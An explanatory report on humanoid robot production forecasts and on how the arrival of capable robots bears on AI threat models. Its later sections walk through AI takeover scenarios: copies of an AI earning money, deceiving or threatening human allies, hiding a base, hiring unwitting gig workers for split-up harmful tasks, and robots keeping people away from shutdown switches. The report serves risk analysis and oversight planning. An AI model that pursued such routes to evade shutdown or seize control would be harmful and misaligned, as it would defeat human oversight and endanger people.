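Few of these robots do work that a person would otherwise do. Counterpoint found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and recording training data. About 19% greeted and guided customers or worked in places such as unstaffed pharmacies. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or about 4,000 robots between them. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. Denain and Rivière call the current growth in humanoids "probably anomalous", because demand for shows and research is a poor guide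 to demand for labour.

Manufacturers' targets are also a poor guide. In July, AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By September it had built 20,000 humanoids in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped over 5,000 of them in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), which leaves fewer than 15,000 for the first nine months of 2026. To meet its target, AgiBot would have to build more humanoids in the last three months of the year than it had built in its entire history up to then, unless the target included other kinds of robot.

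Prices already seem low enough for wide use, if the robots could do the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a price of about $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized humanoid, the G1, and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and earned nearly $300 million, so its average revenue per humanoid was at most about $31,000. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to sell 446,000 humanoids for $15 billion in 2030, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The average would then be about $34,000, perhaps because the bank expects buyers to move from small entertainment robots to larger working ones.

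### From 50,000 to a billion

If annual output starts at 50,000 and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

50,000 × 2^(t/T)

Annual production would have to double 7.6 times to reach 10 million robots and 14.3 times to reach a billion. The total number built passes each figure somewhat earlier because it includes all previous years' output.

| Milestone | Years if output doubles every year | Years if output doubles every three years |
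|---|---|---|
| 10 million built in total | 7 | 16 |
| 10 million built per year | 8 | 23 |
| 1 billion built in total | 13 | 36 |
| 1 billion built per year | 14 | 43 |

Denain and Rivière found that output doubles about every three years on average across five types of robot, though output of quadrupeds has doubled more than once a year. If output of humanoids grew at the pace of robot arms, it would take over a century to reach a billion a year.

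The growth rate matters far more than the starting number. If the Chinese industry body is right that there are twice as many humanoids, each date arrives one doubling earlier, which is one year in the fast case and three in the slow one. Wear also matters little. If robots lasted only five years, 97% of those ever built would still be working in the fast case. About two thirds would still be working in the slow case, which would delay the first billion working robots by a year and a half.

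Humanoid output is growing faster than either rate. Counterpoint counted almost four times as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. But market researchers don't expect this to last. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which would mean output doubling about every 14 months. IDC doesn't assume a breakthrough that suddenly makes robots useful for most manual work.

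### What a rush of demand could do

Denain and Rivière considered that breakthrough directly. They compared how much the output of complicated products multiplied each year before and after wars suddenly created a need for them.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
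| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They took 1.4 to 2.2 as the typical range for the ratio. Output of quadruped robots, for example, now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At those ratios, a demand shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months.

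They then assumed that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise that to between 10 and 30 million a year. This estimate could be too low, because robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth more than any product in the table, or too high, because wartime production was helped by governments that could order car factories to make tanks.

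An estimate based on what factories need is lower. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if budget is not a constraint, and over two years in most Western countries, although converting an old car factory can take less than a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That figure assumes that Agility's RoboFab, a US factory, reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It currently makes no more than 500. Staffing is less of a problem, since running the plants would take only 40,000 to 120,000 people.

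The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year, so either supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any. Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers or more. If Brooks is right that robots need far better hands, the robots may arrive later and also be slower to mass-produce.

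Reducers must be made to tight tolerances, but they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Taking both factories and parts into account, Denain and Rivière conclude that after such a shock, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

These estimates assume that people run the whole effort. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out advanced AI that manages the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

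### How AI could shorten the wait

The argument that AI would speed things up has four steps, each of which needs more from robots than the one before:

1. AI writes control software and designs motors, hands and gears, so a new robot takes less engineering time.
2. It builds better simulators and runs more practice in them, so engineers need fewer trials on real machines.
3. It directs people who have no special training, telling them what to assemble, measure or repair. This lets factories expand before robots are good with their hands.
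4. Robots do the physical work as well, including building factories and more robots.

Anthropic has tested a small part of the first step. In August 2025, eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that could not. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

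Most of the Claude team's advantage came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude gave up too soon on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But the team without Claude was quicker at writing a program to steer the robot, while the Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Claude's help didn't prevent simple mistakes. The Claude team told its robot to walk forward at a metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

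In 2025 the best Claude model couldn't even connect to the robot without human help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

| | Total time |
|---|---|
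| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | under 10 minutes |

The model still couldn't nudge the ball back to the starting point. It could get the robot behind the ball, but couldn't correct its pushes as the ball rolled off course. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience managed to program this.

Two teams and one day of trivial tasks are too little to measure how much AI speeds up robotics research. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed them more than it would slow most people. The later result is more striking because the gain is so large, but all of that gain was in software for a robot that somebody else had designed and built. The physical part of a robotics project would take as long as before. Anthropic lists the time needed for trial and error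 in the physical world as a major uncertainty.

### Robots that build robots

In the first two phases of Forethought's industrial explosion, AI would direct people, and then robots would build robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill add a third phase, atomically precise manufacturing, which would build things by controlling individual atoms. They also discuss a case for output doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would set.

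If the number of robots doubled every week, a million would become a billion in ten weeks. Today's factories can't support that pace, since even the fastest take six months to build. Weekly doubling would need a very different way of making things, such as atomically precise manufacturing, but nobody has yet shown that it can make large machines.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives a slower and better-supported estimate. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the machines and buildings each industry has. In simplified form, the calculation finds the growth rate g that balances

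x = Ax + (δ + g)Kx

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is the materials, parts and energy that this output uses up, Kx is the machines and buildings it requires, and δ is the share of those that wears out each year. People don't appear in the equation, because robots and computer chips replace them and the economy can manufacture both. Nothing is left over for consumption, so g is the fastest the economy could grow.

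Binder finds that such an economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. If half of the output went to people instead of back into growth, the economy would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. He assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology beyond the AI itself.

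His result applies to an economy that is already automated, and reaching that point would take longer. He expects electricity generation to double from today's level in about four years, and to double again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

That early growth doesn't depend much on robots building robots. In Denain and Rivière's plausible case, people raise humanoid output from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million a year in three years, so it doubles every six to eight months, faster than Binder's fully automated economy does. A small industry can grow quickly by taking parts, workers and electricity from a much larger economy. Once robot-making is a large part of the economy, it can grow only as fast as its suppliers do. AI's biggest effect on production may therefore be to keep rapid growth going after the first tens of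 millions of robots, when a human-run expansion would start to run out of workers and materials.

### What could slow it down

Binder's argument depends most on its first assumption, that AI able to do every remote job could also control machines well enough to do physical work. He points out that remotely operated arms have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. These examples are a good reply to Brooks, because they show that a skilled person can do a lot with a crude hand. But those people had already learned by touch how objects behave, and a cable-operated hook does pass some of the force back to the wearer. The zero scores on *Robots' Last Exam* show that AI doesn't yet have such skill.

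His case for cheap labour also assumes that a robot works as fast as a person. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it took ten times as long on each task, as some robots now do, it would take more than a year to pay for itself, not counting repairs and remote help.

Some tasks might be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is right if the freed workers can do the remaining task, but if it takes years to learn, as repairing precision machine tools might, the shortage would come much sooner.

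Physical work also takes time that better planning can't remove. AgiBot took about four months to get its first workstation running at a customer's factory, although it could then copy the workstation in one or two weeks. AI might shorten the four months, but somebody still has to install the robot, watch it fail and adjust it. Engineers at a new gear factory also have to test the machines before the factory can sell its gears.

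Raw materials would be a weaker limit. Mining makes up only about 1% of US output, so the economy could afford much more expensive minerals. Cheap oil would run out after output grew severalfold. Binder estimates that if countries also chose not to burn coal and gas, output would double about every two years instead of every year.

Regulation is the hardest limit to assess. Binder accepts that it will slow deployment, and Forethought summarises his result as roughly annual doubling even with heavy regulation. Binder argues that competition would stop any country from restricting robots for long, because countries that allowed them would become much richer than those that didn't. Self-driving cars show that approval can take many years even when the machines work. But cars share public streets with people who never agreed to the risk, and an automated factory can keep people out. Regulators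 may therefore delay robots in homes and hospitals much longer than robots that make other robots.

### Disagreement that remains once capability is assumed

Economists expect far less than Binder does, even when they assume that capable robots exist. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, robots can help in any home or factory in the world as cheaply and reliably as people.

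The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, and by 3.5% if the rapid scenario came true. The AI specialists' median for that scenario was 5.3%. At 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in about 20 years.

Part of the gap comes from what each side measures. Binder forecasts physical output rather than GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse as machines made more of them. But the economists also predicted only modest changes in employment. In the rapid scenario, they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% today, and attributed only about half of that fall to AI. They mentioned slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure, politics and an ageing population. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

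Karger and colleagues then divided the variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts, separating disagreement between economists from each economist's own uncertainty.

| Source of variation | GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
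| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the disagreement comes from different views of what AI would do to the economy, rather than of how capable AI will be. Economists do disagree about capability, though. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

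The economists' disagreement about capability adds little to their total disagreement about growth because they think capability has little effect on growth. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, and both believe it would add one percentage point to growth. Their forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points. If both believed it would add 100 points, as Binder's estimate for physical output roughly implies, their forecasts would differ by 13 points. People who share Binder's view of the economy would disagree mainly about when capable AI will arrive.

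Like the LEAP question about scenarios for 2030, this survey combined mental and physical skills in each scenario. When respondents departed from the descriptions, they most often assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Some of the disagreement about economic effects may therefore come from disagreement about robots, though Karger and colleagues think this effect is small.

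For physical automation, the survey suggests that agreeing on when capable robots will arrive would still leave much of the disagreement about when they will be widely used. A forecaster who expects capable robots later can even expect wide use sooner. For example, one forecaster might expect capable robots in 2030 and another in 2040. Both think factories will be making 500,000 a year when capable robots arrive, but the first expects output to double every three years after that, while the second expects AI to help it double every year. The first forecaster's total would reach a billion robots in about 2057, and the second's at the end of 2050.

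## Which threat models depend on robots

A threat model is an account of who or what might cause a harm, and how. Most threat models for AI don't need robots. For example, criminals can use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers over the internet. In many other plans, human helpers can do the physical work. Robots matter most in threat models where AI would have to manage without people, because power stations and chip factories don't run for long without staff.

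Experts disagree most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over people against their will. Some think an AI system could get all the physical help it needs by hiring, deceiving or threatening people. Others think its dependence on people would prevent a takeover, or at least delay one by decades.

### Six kinds of physical reach

| What the AI system acts through | Example of serious harm | Available in December 2026? |
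|---|---|---|
| A network connection only | Data theft, fraud, manipulation of public opinion | Yes |
| People it persuades, pays or deceives | Jobs whose real purpose the workers don't know | Yes, on a small scale |
| Connected machines and infrastructure | Power cuts, fuel shortages, damaged equipment | Yes, where operators leave systems exposed |
| Automated laboratories | Misuse of biology or chemistry | Partly, since people still do much of the handling |
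| Drones and weapons | Armed attacks | The machines exist, but people arm and command them |
| A robot workforce able to replace people | AI that keeps industry running after removing people from power, or killing them | No |

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson write that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands". That leaves out the pumps, switches and drones that computers already control. Drones and laboratory machines are also robots in the broad sense. Only the threat model in the last row requires general-purpose robots, which can do most physical jobs about as well as people.

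*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, also describes serious harms that don't depend on robots. It concludes that AI could do significant harm even if it doesn't improve dramatically, citing cyberattacks, research that can be used for harm as well as good, AI systems operating outside human control, and people's dependence on AI. In its most extreme scenario, misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, pose severe risks. That scenario differs from the others because its AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, not because it has capable robots.

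### Networks and infrastructure

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (FBI, 2026) describes AI speeding up several stages of an intrusion, from scouting a network to copying its data. "Super intelligence" here means AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that a presidential order prescribes the term. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

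The FBI's warning is less about physical damage than it sounds. The sectors include government and law enforcement, and the stages it lists end with stolen data, not stopped pumps or power cuts. The FBI also blames people who use AI, not AI systems acting on their own. The warning is therefore good evidence for the first row of the table but weak evidence for the third.

Hackers have rarely caused major physical disruption. In 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important cases of the previous 15 years, and the expert named three. Lee describes them in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI). A computer worm slowed Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010. An attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut power to about 200,000 people. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of a US fuel pipeline, which shut down for a few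 days.

Lee concluded that such attacks would still be a nuisance rather than an existential threat if AI made them 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging. He is right that a country could survive this, but "nuisance" is too mild. Three cases in 15 years would become 20 a year, and a Ukrainian-style attack ten times as large would leave two million people without power.

Ukrainian workers restored the power within hours because they could bypass the computers. Defenders have this advantage as long as people can operate the switches by hand. Companies could weaken it if they replaced those workers with general-purpose robots connected to the same networks. The robots would also give attackers more machines to hijack.

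### People as an AI system's hands

RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the founder built it in a day and a half. An agent can search profiles by skill or location and message workers without human involvement.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. The paper argues that such services remove an obstacle to attacks. Before them, anyone who needed physical help with a crime had to find accomplices through personal contacts or hidden forums, which was slow and hard to automate.

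Registrations are a poor guide to how much work people do for AI agents. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who tried gigging there for two days and earned nothing. heise online's *Rent a human* adds that people rather than AI agents write some of the requests, and that some requests are nonsense probably meant to feed the hype. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), early measurements showed both real use by agents and several kinds of abuse, but researchers would have to repeat the measurements on other platforms before generalising.

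Lee doubted in 2023 that AI could get much out of people this way. He argued that people trust old friends more than strangers, and that an AI system has no friends and can't meet anyone in person. He thought it might trick someone into sending money, but that it would need "co-conspirators" who work for it for months or years and keep the work secret from their families.

However, a hired worker doesn't have to be loyal or even know there is a plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that marketplaces will have to look for harmful combinations of tasks that seem harmless one by one. This is a good reply to Lee when a plan can be divided into short, ordinary jobs. It works less well for a plan that needs a factory, because the staff would see every day what they were making.

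### Laboratories and drones

Beginners need manual skill as well as good advice to do laboratory work. In a 2026 trial by the research group Active Site, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on standard biology procedures, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the main series of tasks, though the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

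An automated laboratory can do manual work that a beginner lacks the skill for. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had designed tens of thousands of reactions for such a laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Staff still had to prepare and load the materials. These laboratories use purpose-built machines in fixed positions, so they can spread long before robots can do everyday tasks such as clearing a restaurant table. General-purpose robots would mainly take over the remaining handling of materials, and could also work in laboratories that nobody has automated.

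Threat models that involve drones depend even less on progress in robotic hands. Drones already fly well, and factories make millions of them a year. Lee, who is sceptical about most takeover scenarios, thinks one of the more plausible existential risks is that armed forces will build increasingly automated drones and then lose control of them because of a hacker or a malfunction.

Drones can't repair the power lines they destroy, and they need people to load, charge and maintain them. An AI system that seized a drone fleet could do great damage within days, but to hold territory for months it would need human crews or robots that could replace them.

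### The case that AI doesn't need a body

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, set out this case in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines an AI system that can do anything a person can do by working remotely. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that its copies want to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could. His argument has five steps:

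1. **Numbers.** Whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.
2. **Money.** The copies could do highly paid work, trade on financial markets and rent more computers.
3. **Allies.** They could win people over with deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later.
4. **A safe base.** Those allies could buy or rent property where the copies would be hard to shut down. On paper it would belong to people, so the authorities might not notice.
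5. **Force.** From there the copies could develop weapons, break into computer systems around the world and have robots built, until they were strong enough to overpower everyone else.

The first step rests on a simple calculation. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second to run:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, a workforce about 6% the size of the world's working-age population. He compares them to a large and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about AI without bodies.

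Critics have questioned most of these steps. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that hundreds of millions of new workers would be useful except in fields that can absorb that much mental work, but still finds the conclusion plausible because the conclusion may not depend on so many copies. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* points out that all the copies would have to coordinate smoothly, an assumption Karnofsky makes openly. If even a few copies warned people, recruiting allies and hiding a base would become much riskier.

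Lee's best reply is that an AI system with an idea for a new weapon would need a lot of help to build it, and could lose control of the weapon to its helpers. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but he couldn't build one alone. The project took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people, and President Truman decided how to use the result.

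Robots matter again in the last step of Karnofsky's argument. He expects that companies will by then have put AI in charge of many robots and perhaps military drones, simply because it is profitable. If they haven't, the AI copies must rely on weapons that require little physical labor, on sabotage, or on human workers. He makes a good case that AI could become dangerous before it has robots, but it is less clear that AI could finish a takeover without them.

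According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book that an AI system might start by paying or blackmailing individuals, then gain power over people by hacking infrastructure, and eventually take control of machinery and robots. They mention a language model that asked its audience on X for money to rent a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that people will openly give an AI system money, but secretly helping it against their own interests is a much bigger step.

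People who argue that an AI system could defeat humanity don't think the argument depends on any particular route. Similarly, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human player without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison is weak because both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system would start with no workforce, land or factories. Lee imagines a modern person sent back 100,000 years who knows all about guns but starves or gets killed before making one. An AI system would be better off than that traveller, though, because factories, couriers and laboratories already exist and accept orders online.

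### The case that AI needs people

In 2025 a team at RAND, a US research organisation, tried to work out how AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, summarised it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team found no plausible way for nuclear war to kill everyone, but couldn't rule out that engineered diseases could. It judged that deliberate, extreme warming of the climate could cause extinction, but was unsure what part AI would play.

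RAND's argument about physical dependence goes as follows:

1. Killing nearly everyone is not enough. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.
2. The AI system would therefore have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, for example to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
3. To act physically, it needs people's help or generally capable robots.
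4. By then, few people would be left to help it or to maintain the power supply and data centres it runs on. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down".
5. An AI system therefore can't cause extinction unless it can survive without human maintainers.

RAND thinks an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. RAND concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

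The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI system could take control without killing everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. Once in control, an AI system would have as much time as it wanted to kill the remaining people. The example is good evidence that conquest can require few deaths, but Germany also had an invading army that could occupy the country, and an AI system would need a substitute for that army.

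The Observatory also suggests that AI could hire people for the physical work. That answers the third premise for preparations, if the workers don't know what they are helping with. Hiring doesn't answer the fourth premise, because AI can't hire people once they are dead.

A better reply comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She argued in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems might take over and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. The systems could then have those people build robots, after which they would no longer need the people. In that case the lack of robots would delay extinction but wouldn't prevent the takeover.

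RAND also assumes that the AI system must survive to finish causing human extinction. A person or AI system willing to be destroyed along with most of humanity would not need to keep the data centres running. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors would then be the only barrier to extinction, and billions of people would already have died.

RAND makes a strong case that AI can't wipe out humanity in one blow while it still depends on people, but that case doesn't cover a takeover that leaves people alive and working. Other obstacles to takeover may matter more at present. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios writes that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world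 systems and resisting shutdown. Of these, only access to real-world systems concerns physical reach, and it needn't involve robots.

### How many people AI would still need

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI population" for AI that could keep its power stations, chip factories, mines and robots running, and go on copying itself indefinitely, if every human suddenly died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), she and Lee debated when such a population might exist. She thinks it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%, gives 50 years as his median, and sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

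They agree that the number of people AI depends on could fall gradually. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to track the number over time. An AI system that had to control ten million workers would need something like a state. If it needed only a thousand, it could coerce or recruit them much as a criminal organisation does, and a small group of willing helpers could become decisive.

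Lee doubts that the number will fall into the thousands soon. Even if machines do 99% of the work in mining, logging and cable repair, people have to be on site for the remaining 1%, and the sites are scattered around the world. He also stresses the importance of unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that a very capable system could work out the rest by trial and error.

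Unskilled people could also take the place of robots for a while. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that highly capable AI could coach untrained workers through construction jobs by phone. Lee thinks a society in which AI directs people through cameras and earpieces could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Whether people would accept it depends on politics and coercion, so it can't be inferred from robot forecasts.

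AI could be self-sufficient with robots that are good at only some jobs. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* uses economic data to identify the jobs that matter for building ever more robots, and finds that they are mainly heavy-industry trades. Waiters, doctors and teachers are hardly needed. Lee adds that cheap, reliable robots with poor dexterity could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Forecasts of household robots are therefore the wrong guide to this threat, which depends more on whether robots can weld, mine and replace broken pumps than on whether they can fold shirts.

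General-purpose robots may not be the only route. Cotra thinks very advanced AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee suspects this would take decades of work on an entirely different kind of technology. Nobody has built such machines, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a century without capable robots as a guarantee of safety.

A robot workforce could be dangerous even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Rulers have always needed soldiers and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. A government or company with enough robots would depend on them much less. AI that does only office work would also weaken workers' bargaining power, but people would still be needed for physical jobs such as driving trucks and guarding government buildings.

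### What the date of capable robots would change

For takeover, the importance of robots depends on how much AI could achieve without them. Suppose a very capable AI system tries to take over. Let h be the chance that people and existing machines give it enough physical reach, and r the chance that robots do if those fall short. The chance that it gets enough reach is then

h + (1 − h) × r

If r is zero until capable robots are common and 50% after that, someone who puts h at 90% will think robots raise the chance from 90% to 95%, while someone who puts h at 10% will think they raise it from 10% to 55%. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the first position and Lee is close to the second, so they can agree on a date for robots and still disagree about how much that date matters.

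All three cases in the table assume the same AI progress in mental work, but that progress is probably linked to progress in robotics. If AI can speed up robotics research, a century without capable robots would suggest that AI had stalled, and every threat in the table would be less likely. The table's dates are for the first capable robots, and factories would then need years to build enough of them to replace a workforce.

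| Threat model | Robots in 2030 | Robots in 2045 | No robots this century | Effect of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation | Same as without robots | Same | Same | Almost none |
| Harm through hired or deceived people | About the same, though robots could do some of the jobs | Same until 2045 | Same as now, and more likely as AI improves | Almost none |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Somewhat more likely in the 2030s, with more machines to hijack and fewer staff on site | Same rise, 15 years later | People can still make repairs by hand | Small |
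| Misuse of biology or chemistry | Somewhat more likely, if robots do the steps that beginners fail at | Depends on purpose-built laboratories until then | Still serious, through skilled people and purpose-built laboratories | Small to moderate |
| Loss of control over drones and weapons | Somewhat worse, because robots could arm and repair them | Serious well before 2045 | Still serious, but a seized fleet soon needs human crews | Small to moderate |
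| AI takeover | More likely from the 2030s | Before 2045, depends on people and existing machines | Only slightly less likely if h is high, much less if h is low | Disputed |
| Owners of robots no longer needing workers or soldiers | Possible by the 2040s | Unlikely before the 2050s | Limited to office work and weapons that need few people | Very large |
| Extinction caused by AI that then survives without people | Possible by the 2040s, or earlier if production grows very fast | Very unlikely before 2045 | Close to zero, unless AI finds a substitute for robots | Almost total |

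## How to plan oversight when the date is so uncertain

A safeguard against capable robots can be worth starting now even if the robots probably won't arrive before it is finished. Whether to start early depends on how much harm a late safeguard would allow, how much money an early one would waste, and how much warning people will get. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has set a safety threshold for embodied capability, and the laws that cover robots deal mainly with accidents.

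### Plans that rely on limited physical reach

People often assume that they can always switch a machine off or disconnect it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, supports this by requiring machines to have a means of cutting them off from all energy sources. This must be lockable if reconnection could endanger someone.

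A plan to switch robots off works only if somebody can reach the switch. It would fail at a site where robots had replaced the staff and could keep people out. It would also fail if the only stop signal for a fleet travelled over a network that an attacker controlled. Even if nothing blocked the shutdown, a hospital that relied on robots to move its patients couldn't safely stop them all at once.

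There would be signs of most of these failures years ahead, because companies would first have to build unstaffed sites and customers would have to become dependent on the robots. Regulators could track these changes by holding drills and timing how long it takes to stop a whole fleet. A drill wouldn't show whether an AI system would resist a real shutdown, though.

Other plans depend on AI needing human workers, who can refuse orders, strike or raise the alarm. AI would no longer need them if robots could maintain power stations, chip factories and mines. That change would probably show over several years as those industries employed fewer people for the same output. But workers can stop being a check while still employed if they don't know what plan their tasks serve, and this might happen without warning.

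A third assumption is that robot factories would give visible warning. They are hard to hide, but the warning could be short. At the wartime growth rates that Denain and Rivière considered, humanoid output would grow from 200,000 to 10 million a year in about 28 to 40 months. A safeguard that takes four years to build would not be ready by then, even if work on it began on the day of the breakthrough.

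Robots could also become common before they become very capable. Companies might sell millions of them for entertainment and simple factory jobs, then install a much better control model in a single update. Everyone would have seen the robots being built, but few people would have had a reason to worry before the update.

### What the AI companies' thresholds cover

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, so anything the frameworks leave out may also be missing from the law.

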